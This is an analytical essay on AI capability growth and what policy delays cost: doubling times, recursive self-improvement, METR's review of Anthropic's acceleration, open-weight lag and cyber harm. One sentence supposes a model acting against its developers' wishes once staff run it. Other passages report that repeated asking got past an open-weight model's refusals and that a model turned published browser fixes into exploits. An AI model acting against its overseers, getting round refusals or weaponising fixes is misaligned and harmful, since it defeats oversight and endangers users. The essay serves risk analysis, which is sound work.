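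The column to use depends on which danger a government fears. Someone who uses an AI agent to break into computers can let it fail repeatedly and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so a 50% horizon on tasks with a clear test of success seems the better guide to that danger. That horizon doubles quickly on both METR's and OpenAI's tasks. A company that wants to hand research over to AI without checking every step needs much higher reliability, so Naam's figures are more relevant to how soon AI could replace researchers.

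Even within research, success rates vary widely by type of task. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run (the process in which a model learns from data), 35% of tasks that involved launching one, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI capability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

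Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on tasks that depend on judgement will remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Two verbal grades a year apart show improvement, but they are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Nobody can yet calculate how much AI capability on these tasks grows during a delay.

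## If AI capability came to double in weeks

In METR's latest trend, the time horizon of AI models doubles every 3.6 months. To double every week, it would have to grow nearly sixteen times as fast. The table shows the effect of a delay at several speeds between these two.

| Doubling time | Growth rate compared with the latest trend | 1 week's delay | 13 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | +4.5% | × 1.8 |
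| 1.8 months | 2 | +9% | × 3.2 |
| 1 month | 3.6 | +17% | × 7.9 |
| 2 weeks | 7.8 | +41% | × 91 |
| 1 week | 15.7 | +100% | × 8,192 |

If capability doubled every week, people would still have time to make a decision, unlike with a fast computer worm, but not for the usual consultation and drafting. The 84 days before the Australian government heard about the intrusion into its Medicare portal would have spanned twelve doublings, so capability would have grown by a factor of 4,096 instead of 1.7. In a quarter, a 35-hour time horizon would grow to about 140 years of full-time work. Nobody can time people on tasks that long, so the measure would have stopped working long before then.

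*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the time horizon doubled every three weeks in 2026 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, but this estimate looks too high. It converts the rise in benchmark scores into 2.86 doublings, which would put Mythos Preview at 87 hours. METR could confirm only "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models in November. Even if 87 hours were right, one jump between two releases would not establish a lasting rate.

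### How AI research could feed on itself

AI companies improve their models by using more computing power and by finding better training methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better methods have cut the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, by a factor of 700.

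If AI models do part of this research, a better model finds improvements sooner, and those improvements make the next model better. Research also gets harder over time, which works against this loop, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between these two forces.

The contest has a precise condition. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and that the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. If the efficiency gained each month then rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up, and doublings become shorter. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by less, growth slows down. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as

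a + b·c > 1,

where a is the percentage by which monthly gains change when efficiency rises by 1% and AI gives no extra help, b is the percentage by which they rise when AI capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency does. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so progress at a steady rate has needed ever more researchers. The product b·c is the contribution of AI.

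Davidson and Houlden (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, modelled the case in which AI does all the research. In such a model, doubling efficiency also doubles the research that AI can do on the same chips. Growth accelerates if that doubling of research leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows if it leads to less than one. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow.

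Cunningham and colleagues tested the condition for present-day companies, where people still direct the research. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so that efficiency grows in step with effort. Based on past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

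With these numbers, the loop has a strength of about 0.6, where 1 would make it self-sustaining. If researchers and computing power keep growing as before, the model's equations imply that capability growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5, times its rate without the loop. A company could therefore double its rate of progress with AI's help and still be below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop.

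The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the present 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

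The 9% figure is also weak because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15% threshold call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

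### Shrinking doubling times

Suppose the feedback does become strong enough, and that the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

3.6 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = 3.6 / (1 − 0.85) = 24 months.

If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, any number of doublings fits within 24 months. Ten doublings take 19 months, compared with 36 months if the doubling time stays the same and 73 months if each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

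At any moment the next doubling takes 15% of the time left until month 24. If that time is τ, the delay multiplier becomes

M = (τ / (τ − d))^4.27,

where the exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.85. M now depends on the date as well as on the length of the delay.

| Time since the start | Growth so far | Time for the next doubling | 1 week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | × 1 | 3.6 months | +4% |
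| 12 months | × 19 | 1.8 months | +9% |
| 18 months | × 370 | 27 days | +18% |
| 21 months | × 7,100 | 2 weeks | +41% |
| 22.5 months | × 137,000 | 1 week | +103% |

If a response due at month 21 comes a week late, capability grows by another 41% during that week, about ten times the weekly growth at the start. The increase depends on when the response is due to take effect, even if the week was lost much earlier. If a government needs 21 months to set up a system of audits and wastes the first week, capability grows by only 4% during the wasted week, but the audits then start a week late, which allows another 41% of growth.

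The time between a trigger and a working response also becomes more dangerous. During a three-month response, capability grows 1.8-fold if the response begins immediately and 19-fold if it begins at month 18. A three-month response that begins after month 21 cannot finish before the formula breaks down.

Doubling times can shrink without any feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. This shift alone can't raise the total's growth above Anthropic's tenfold a year.

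### Where the acceleration would stop

At month 24 the formula gives an infinite capability, which is impossible, so the doubling time must stop shrinking before then. The shortest doubling time that companies can reach determines the most that a week's delay can add to capability. If no doubling can take less than a month, growth becomes slower than in the table after about 17 months. Capability then doubles 14 or 15 times by month 24, and a week's delay never adds more than 17%.

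One limit is the time it takes to train and test a model. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, or roughly one a month. If new models kept arriving monthly while capability doubled weekly, each would have to be about sixteen times as capable as the last. Otherwise the company would have to train models much faster or improve them without training new ones.

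Research also includes steps that AI may not be able to shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If such steps make up 30% of the time an advance now takes, making everything else instantaneous would speed up research by a factor of 3.3 at most. For research to become sixteen times as fast, these steps could make up no more than about 6% of that time. Researchers could relax this limit by running smaller experiments or choosing them better, which AI might help with.

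Experiments need chips as well as time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and the rest to final training runs. The world's stock of AI chips doubles only about every seven months, so if AI researchers need more experiments to find more improvements, they would soon be waiting for chips. How much this would slow them depends on how far good ideas can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

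Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Progress then returns to the pace at which people improve the other step, unless AI learns to improve it too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents doing research to robots picking apples, to examine the common view that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. METR had AI models try the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record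 and made only small further gains. The models were from the first half of that year, before most of the evidence that METR gathered at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The company had set a threshold of two years of progress in one, and planned to have much stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reached that rate. It invited METR to check the claim. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November.

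METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae reports that Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

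METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI has added about 80% of the old pace and everything else has added 20%. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours said on a podcast about the findings that the timing fits, because the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. She said hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

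Staff polls gave a far higher number. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered casually and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such questions.

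METR's full report was about 100 pages long. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It said it had seen no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months, but that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times and it was not confident.

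Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In his statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its line.

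The philosopher Toby Ord gave a lower estimate. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for such a jump, the published scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true, so on the public evidence Ord's estimate could still be right.

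The figure may be too high for other reasons too. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, which could mean that the company was catching up after an unusually slow period. The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to grade. But it may miss some progress. Its mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

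### Whether the 3.6-month trend includes the speed-up

If METR's factor of two applied in full to the 3.6-month trend, the time horizon would double every 1.8 months. A week's delay would multiply it by 1.09 and a year's delay by about 100. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a year's delay would multiply it by about 20 to 1,000.

But the trend probably includes part of the speed-up already. METR updated it in November 2026, about a year after the speed-up began at Anthropic, and evaluated models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose the trend covers two years, with progress twice as fast in the second. An average doubling time of 3.6 months would then mean 5.4 months in the first year and 2.7 in the second, and a week's delay today would add about 6%.

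The public trend also leaves out unreleased models. It follows the best models from any company, while METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so if Anthropic was partly catching up, its models would have improved faster than the best models overall. The published time horizons show no clear acceleration so far. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was even shorter than its November figure, although the two estimates used different tasks.

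### Forecasts and doubts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates on when it expects AI to automate research. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gave median forecasts for this milestone of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. An August update shortened the group's timelines slightly.

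After METR's report, the group moved its dates much closer. In *AI 2027*, AI research does not reach double speed until early 2027, so METR's finding puts Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the November update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group thinks a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research entirely, is at least as likely as not to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50% and says that people who treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline are overreacting.

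Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within a year. Both are reacting to a report whose main evidence they have not seen, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Some sceptics think the recent pace is temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because growth in reinforcement learning would slow. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could expand it quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. The November trend, still about tenfold a year, does not yet show the slowdown, though the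 prediction runs to the end of 2027.

Others doubt that progress on measurable tasks extends to other tasks. The research institute Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth kept rising at a steady rate. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on that kind of work. Under Cunningham and colleagues' theory, AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grows no faster than before. Naam's data on real work, which show slow growth in reliable performance, would fit that pattern.

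A forecast based on shrinking doubling times depends heavily on how quickly they shrink. If each doubling is 15% shorter than the last, the formula gives infinite capability after 24 months. At 10% this takes 36 months, and at 5% it takes six years. To tell 15% from 10% after three doublings, forecasters would have to distinguish a doubling time of 2.2 months from one of 2.6. METR's January interval for the doubling time since 2023 was more than four times as wide as that difference.

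## Whether harm grows as fast as capability

A COVID-19 infection is itself a harm, and a fairly steady share of infections end in death, so doubling infections roughly doubles the harm. A model's longer time horizon causes harm only when someone misuses the model or it does something its developers did not intend. M measures how much capability grows during a delay. To estimate the resulting harm, a government also needs a damage function, which converts a level of capability into an amount of harm.

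### The choice of unit

The shape of the growth depends on how people measure capability. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly since 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold and the index rose from 126 to 155. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the index's rise at about 15 points a year since April 2024, and about 8 before that. Epoch AI now puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a week's delay adds about 0.27 points whenever it happens.

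Both measures describe much the same progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index, which places models and benchmarks on one scale according to how well each model scores on each benchmark. They then compared each model's capability on that scale, C, with its time horizon, h, and found a close fit (R² of 0.85) with

h = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

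Each rise of 0.19 in C therefore doubles the time horizon. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so their time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. Linear growth in C means exponential growth in the time horizon, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing them with its index.

A percentage rise in the index is meaningless because the index's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 66%. On Epoch's published index, which uses the same method with different numbering, the rise is 19%.

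The time horizon has a natural zero and, unlike a percentage score on a test, no ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR introduced it partly because a score that stops at 100% cannot show whether growth is exponential. But equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated how hard each one is for AI models. They found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

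### Harm in proportion to the time horizon

If doubling the time horizon doubles the harm, M applies to harm as it does to infections. At METR's latest rate, a week's delay adds 4.5% to the harm and a year's delay multiplies it by ten.

Harm could also grow faster or slower than the horizon. If harm grows with the horizon raised to the power p, a delay that multiplies the horizon by M multiplies harm by M^p. With p = 2, a year's delay multiplies harm by about 100 and a week's delay adds 9%. With p = ½, a year's delay multiplies harm by about 3.2 and a week's delay adds 2%. p matters as much as the doubling time T, since doubling p has the same effect as halving T. METR can measure T, but measuring p requires a record of harm to compare with the horizon.

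If harm instead rises in proportion to points on Epoch's index, each week of delay adds the same amount of harm as the last. Waiting to see what happens would then be about as safe as with any other threat that grows linearly.

### A threshold at an unknown level

Some harms may begin only when a model can do an entire job, such as breaking into a company's network from start to finish. Suppose one such harm begins at an unknown threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere in the next six doublings of the time horizon. Six doublings would take the horizon from 35 hours to 2,240 hours, a little over a year of full-time work. Suppose too that safeguards prevent the harm if they are working when a model crosses the threshold, and are useless if they come later.

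A delay then matters only if a model crosses the threshold during it. The probability of this is the delay's share of the six doublings,

P = (d/T) / 6,

up to a maximum of 1.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 week | Risk from 1 week's delay | Growth in 13 weeks | Risk from 13 weeks' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | +4.5% | 1.1% | × 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 month | +17% | 3.8% | × 7.9 | 50% |
| 1 week | +100% | 17% | × 8,192 | 100% |

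If crossing the threshold unprepared would cost £100 billion, a week's delay costs about £1.1 billion on average at the present rate and £17 billion if capability doubles every week. This cost is proportional to d/T, so doubling the delay or halving the doubling time doubles the risk. Halving the doubling time also squares the growth factor, M. Over 13 weeks, M is about 4,600 times as large at the fastest growth rate in the table as at the slowest, while the risk is about seven times as large.

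The risk from a week's delay also rises as doublings pass without harm. After three safe doublings, the threshold must lie in the remaining three, so a week's delay carries a 2% risk. Safe doublings are reassuring only to someone who thinks the range may contain no threshold.

The calculation spreads the probability evenly over doublings of the 80% horizon. Spreading it evenly over points on Epoch's index gives about the same answer because, as Naam notes, roughly five points have corresponded to one doubling. Spreading it evenly over hours of that horizon instead puts half of the probability in the last doubling, which contains half of the hours. Later delays would then be much riskier. A week's delay now would carry a risk of only 0.07%, compared with 4.4% for the final week of the range.

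Models may also cross a threshold in one jump. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend. A government that had timed its preparations by the trend would have been seven months late. Lyptus Research estimates, according to *The Decoder*, that the time horizon for offensive cyber tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, seven months is 1.2 doublings, so on the assumptions above there was a one-in-five chance that the threshold lay within the extra progress from this single release. Jumps like this don't change the average weekly risk over many releases, but they concentrate it in a few weeks.

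The date that matters depends on the harm. Criminals can misuse a model only once they have access to it, usually after its release. A model that acts against its developers' wishes can do damage as soon as staff start running it, so a response to that danger starts late if it is timed by published horizons.

### Defences that grow too

The threshold itself can move. If companies fix their software and monitor their networks better, an attacker needs a more capable model to do the same damage. Suppose that harm depends on the ratio of attackers' capability to the strength of defences, and that both grow exponentially. The ratio then grows at the difference between the two growth rates, and its doubling time is

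T = 1 / (1/Tₐ − 1/T_d),

where Tₐ is the doubling time of attackers' capability and T_d that of defences. If attackers' capability doubles every six months and defences double every nine, the ratio doubles every 18 months. A year's delay in restraining attackers multiplies the ratio by 1.6, compared with 4 if defences had stood still. If both double every six months, the ratio doesn't change at all.

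If the defensive work itself is delayed, however, the effect lasts. Defences that double every nine months but start growing a week late stay a week behind, so the ratio of attackers' capability to defences is 1.8% higher on every later date. This is true even if defences grow faster than attackers' capability.

The formula treats attack and defence as separate, but defensive work can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The attacks covered six releases of the browser and cost roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the weakness, so faster repair helps only if users also receive the update quickly. In such cases, a delay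 of days between publishing a fix and delivering it may matter more than the monthly growth in capability.

### What a pause can undo

A lockdown that works makes an epidemic shrink, but if a government halts the training of new models, the existing ones keep their abilities, so the decline rate s is zero. The formula for the extra time under control measures, r·d/s, then has no finite value. At the latest growth rate from METR, halting a week late leaves the best models with a time horizon 4.5% longer than they would have had, and extending the halt doesn't undo the increase.

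Harm can still decline during a pause if defences keep improving. In the example above, attackers' capability stays constant while defences double every nine months, so the ratio of capability to defences halves every nine months. Each week of delay before the pause then takes an extra three and a half days of pause to undo. A pause is therefore much less valuable if people don't use the time to strengthen defences.

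A company can also reduce the capability available to attackers by withdrawing a model or restricting who may use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this works only for closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters that make it work, remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. AISI found that simply asking again a few times was enough to get past the built-in refusals of one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

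### The deadline set by open-weight models

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can limit access while defenders prepare, but only until an open-weight model catches up. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index.

These two figures don't fit together well, because at 14 points a year an 8-point gap takes nearly seven months to close. The best closed models were improving unusually fast at the time, gaining 6.6 points between mid-December and late April, but even at that rate closing the gap would take more than five months. Four months is the safer figure for planning.

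Other estimates of the lag, for cybersecurity in particular, are mostly longer.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |

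AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, but Epoch's general figure rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June 2026, but rates it well below the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

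The lag also differs by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known weaknesses, but trailed both on a test of turning weaknesses into attacks. An attacker needs both skills, so defenders have until models like this catch up on the weaker one.

With a deadline, the harm from a week's delay depends on how much time there is to spare. Suppose hospitals need three months to replace their vulnerable systems and an equally capable open-weight model is four months away. They can then start a week late and still finish in time. If the work takes five months, hospitals are exposed for about 30 days even if they start promptly, and whatever the value of M, a week's delay increases this by nearly a quarter, to 37 days.

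The developer of an open-weight model can also extend the deadline. In August 2026, Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled settings, according to Axios. By mid-October, Epoch listed the model as open-weight.

### A simulated network attack

AISI's tests show why capability and harm can increase by very different amounts. In a simulation called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps to break into a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times and counted how many steps the model completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

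A model that completes 11 of the 32 steps has finished about a third of the attack, but it has done little damage if the valuable data lie at the end of the chain. Suppose for simplicity that a model has the same chance of success at every step and that one failure ends the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
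| 99% | 72% |

Halving the failure rate per step from 10% to 5% makes a complete attack nearly six times as likely, but halving it from 2% to 1% makes it only 1.4 times as likely. Harm from such attacks could therefore lag behind capability for a long time, overtake it over a few releases, and then level off. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the rise would come earlier.

The simulated network has no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from its larger set of short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

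Harm depends on how much attackers can spend as well as on capability. According to *The Decoder*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on offensive tasks when it could use two million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger token budget alone raised the time horizon as much as ten months of progress would at the measured rate. Falling prices have a similar effect. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimates $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. At the lower price, an attacker can make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money. Harm could therefore keep rising during a pause in capability because attacks get cheaper.

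### Recorded harm

If harm were proportional to the time horizon, AI-assisted attacks would now do about ten times as much damage each year. Even incomplete records would show such growth if the share of attacks reported and traced to AI stayed constant. The public evidence is much thinner than such records. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use such tools, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a growth rate.

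Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. By then the time horizon had grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-4. If these officials were right that the dramatic change still lay ahead, harm had not been growing in proportion to the horizon. Their view fits a threshold or a steep S-shaped curve better. But it is a forecast by people with access to secret evidence and a duty to warn early, so it is not enough to establish the shape of the damage function.

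### The comparison with COVID-19

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared doubts about AI progress with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic in a post called *Failing to understand the exponential, again* (27 September 2025). In those weeks, many commentators treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility, although the growth in cases already pointed to one. Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, made the comparison famous in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), which asked readers to think back to February 2020 and remember how their lives had changed over about three weeks.

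The comparison is somewhat useful as a warning about forecasting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls repeated underestimates of AI progress "exponential blindness", and there were many in the preceding years. But the speeds are very different, since the time horizon takes nearly seven months to grow as much as England's cases did in a week. Schrittwieser also expects near-term progress to be fast but smooth, with no sudden break, according to a summary of his interview in *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*

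Most critics of the comparison accept that capability is growing quickly but dispute the inference from capability to harm. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, grants the rapid progress but calls the analogy with February 2020 fundamentally wrong. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, praises parts of Shumer's essay but rejects the comparison. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises a debate on Coogan's talk show, reports the argument that the virus threatened everyone at once, whereas AI will affect one occupation after another, and that a surgeon or a teacher would not experience February 2026 as a turning point. It also mentions a jobs report with more than 130,000 new positions, twice the forecast. That is evidence against mass unemployment at the time, but a national total could hide losses in the few occupations most exposed to AI.

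TBPN Digest also argues that exponential growth always meets limits, and says that COVID-19 grew until saturation. But England's first wave ended with most people still susceptible. A reader of the newsletter Latent Space gave a better explanation, that growth slowed because people took the warnings seriously. The case for acting early is stronger if people stop an epidemic by changing their behaviour than if it burns out by itself. A shortage of chips may slow AI progress whatever governments do, but that would limit the harm only if it happened before models became dangerous.

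Pavón makes the strongest case against the comparison in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. He writes that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while markets, regulation, procurement, legal liability and organisational inertia all stand between AI and its effects. This is a good reason to expect job losses to lag well behind capability, since an employer has to buy a system, fit it into its work and accept responsibility for its mistakes. It is a weaker reason to expect cyberattacks to lag, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and use it the same day. A hospital has to go through procurement before it can replace its vulnerable systems, so the inertia Pavón describes slows defence more than attack.

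## When waiting a week is worth it

A government that hears of a possible threat can act at once or wait a week to learn whether the threat is real. If it acts and the threat isn't real, it burdens people with measures they didn't need. If it waits and the threat is real, the threat grows that week by a factor of M, the delay multiplier.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, D the harm it does if the government acts now, and C the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that harm grows in proportion to the threat and that a week is enough to settle the question. We can leave out the cost of measures against a real threat, because the government pays it either way. Acting now has an expected cost of

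p·D + (1 − p)·C.

If the government waits, it avoids the false alarm, but a real threat does M times as much harm, so the expected cost is p·D·M. Acting now is better when

p > C / (C + D(M − 1)).

If C equals D, a government should act now when p > 1/M. For England's epidemic in March 2020, M was 3.8 for one week, so the break-even probability is 26%. For a threat that doubles weekly, it is 50%. At METR's latest growth rate for AI, it is 96%, so a government should wait the week unless it is almost certain the threat is real. The break-even probability falls quickly as the harm rises above the cost of a false alarm.

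| Threat | M for one week | D = C | D = 10C | D = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, England, March 2020 | 3.8 | 26% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Any threat that doubles weekly | 2 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Ebola, doubling every 20 days | 1.275 | 78% | 27% | 3.5% |
| AI time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 1.045 | 96% | 69% | 18% |

On 29 January 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told ministers that the reasonable worst case had a 10% likelihood, according to minutes shown at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). If the threat and a false alarm would do equal harm, 10% is too low to justify acting, even when the threat nearly quadruples every week. If the threat would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, 10% is about three times the break-even probability. Nobody could have measured M for Britain at that point, so these figures only illustrate how much the answer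 depends on the stakes.

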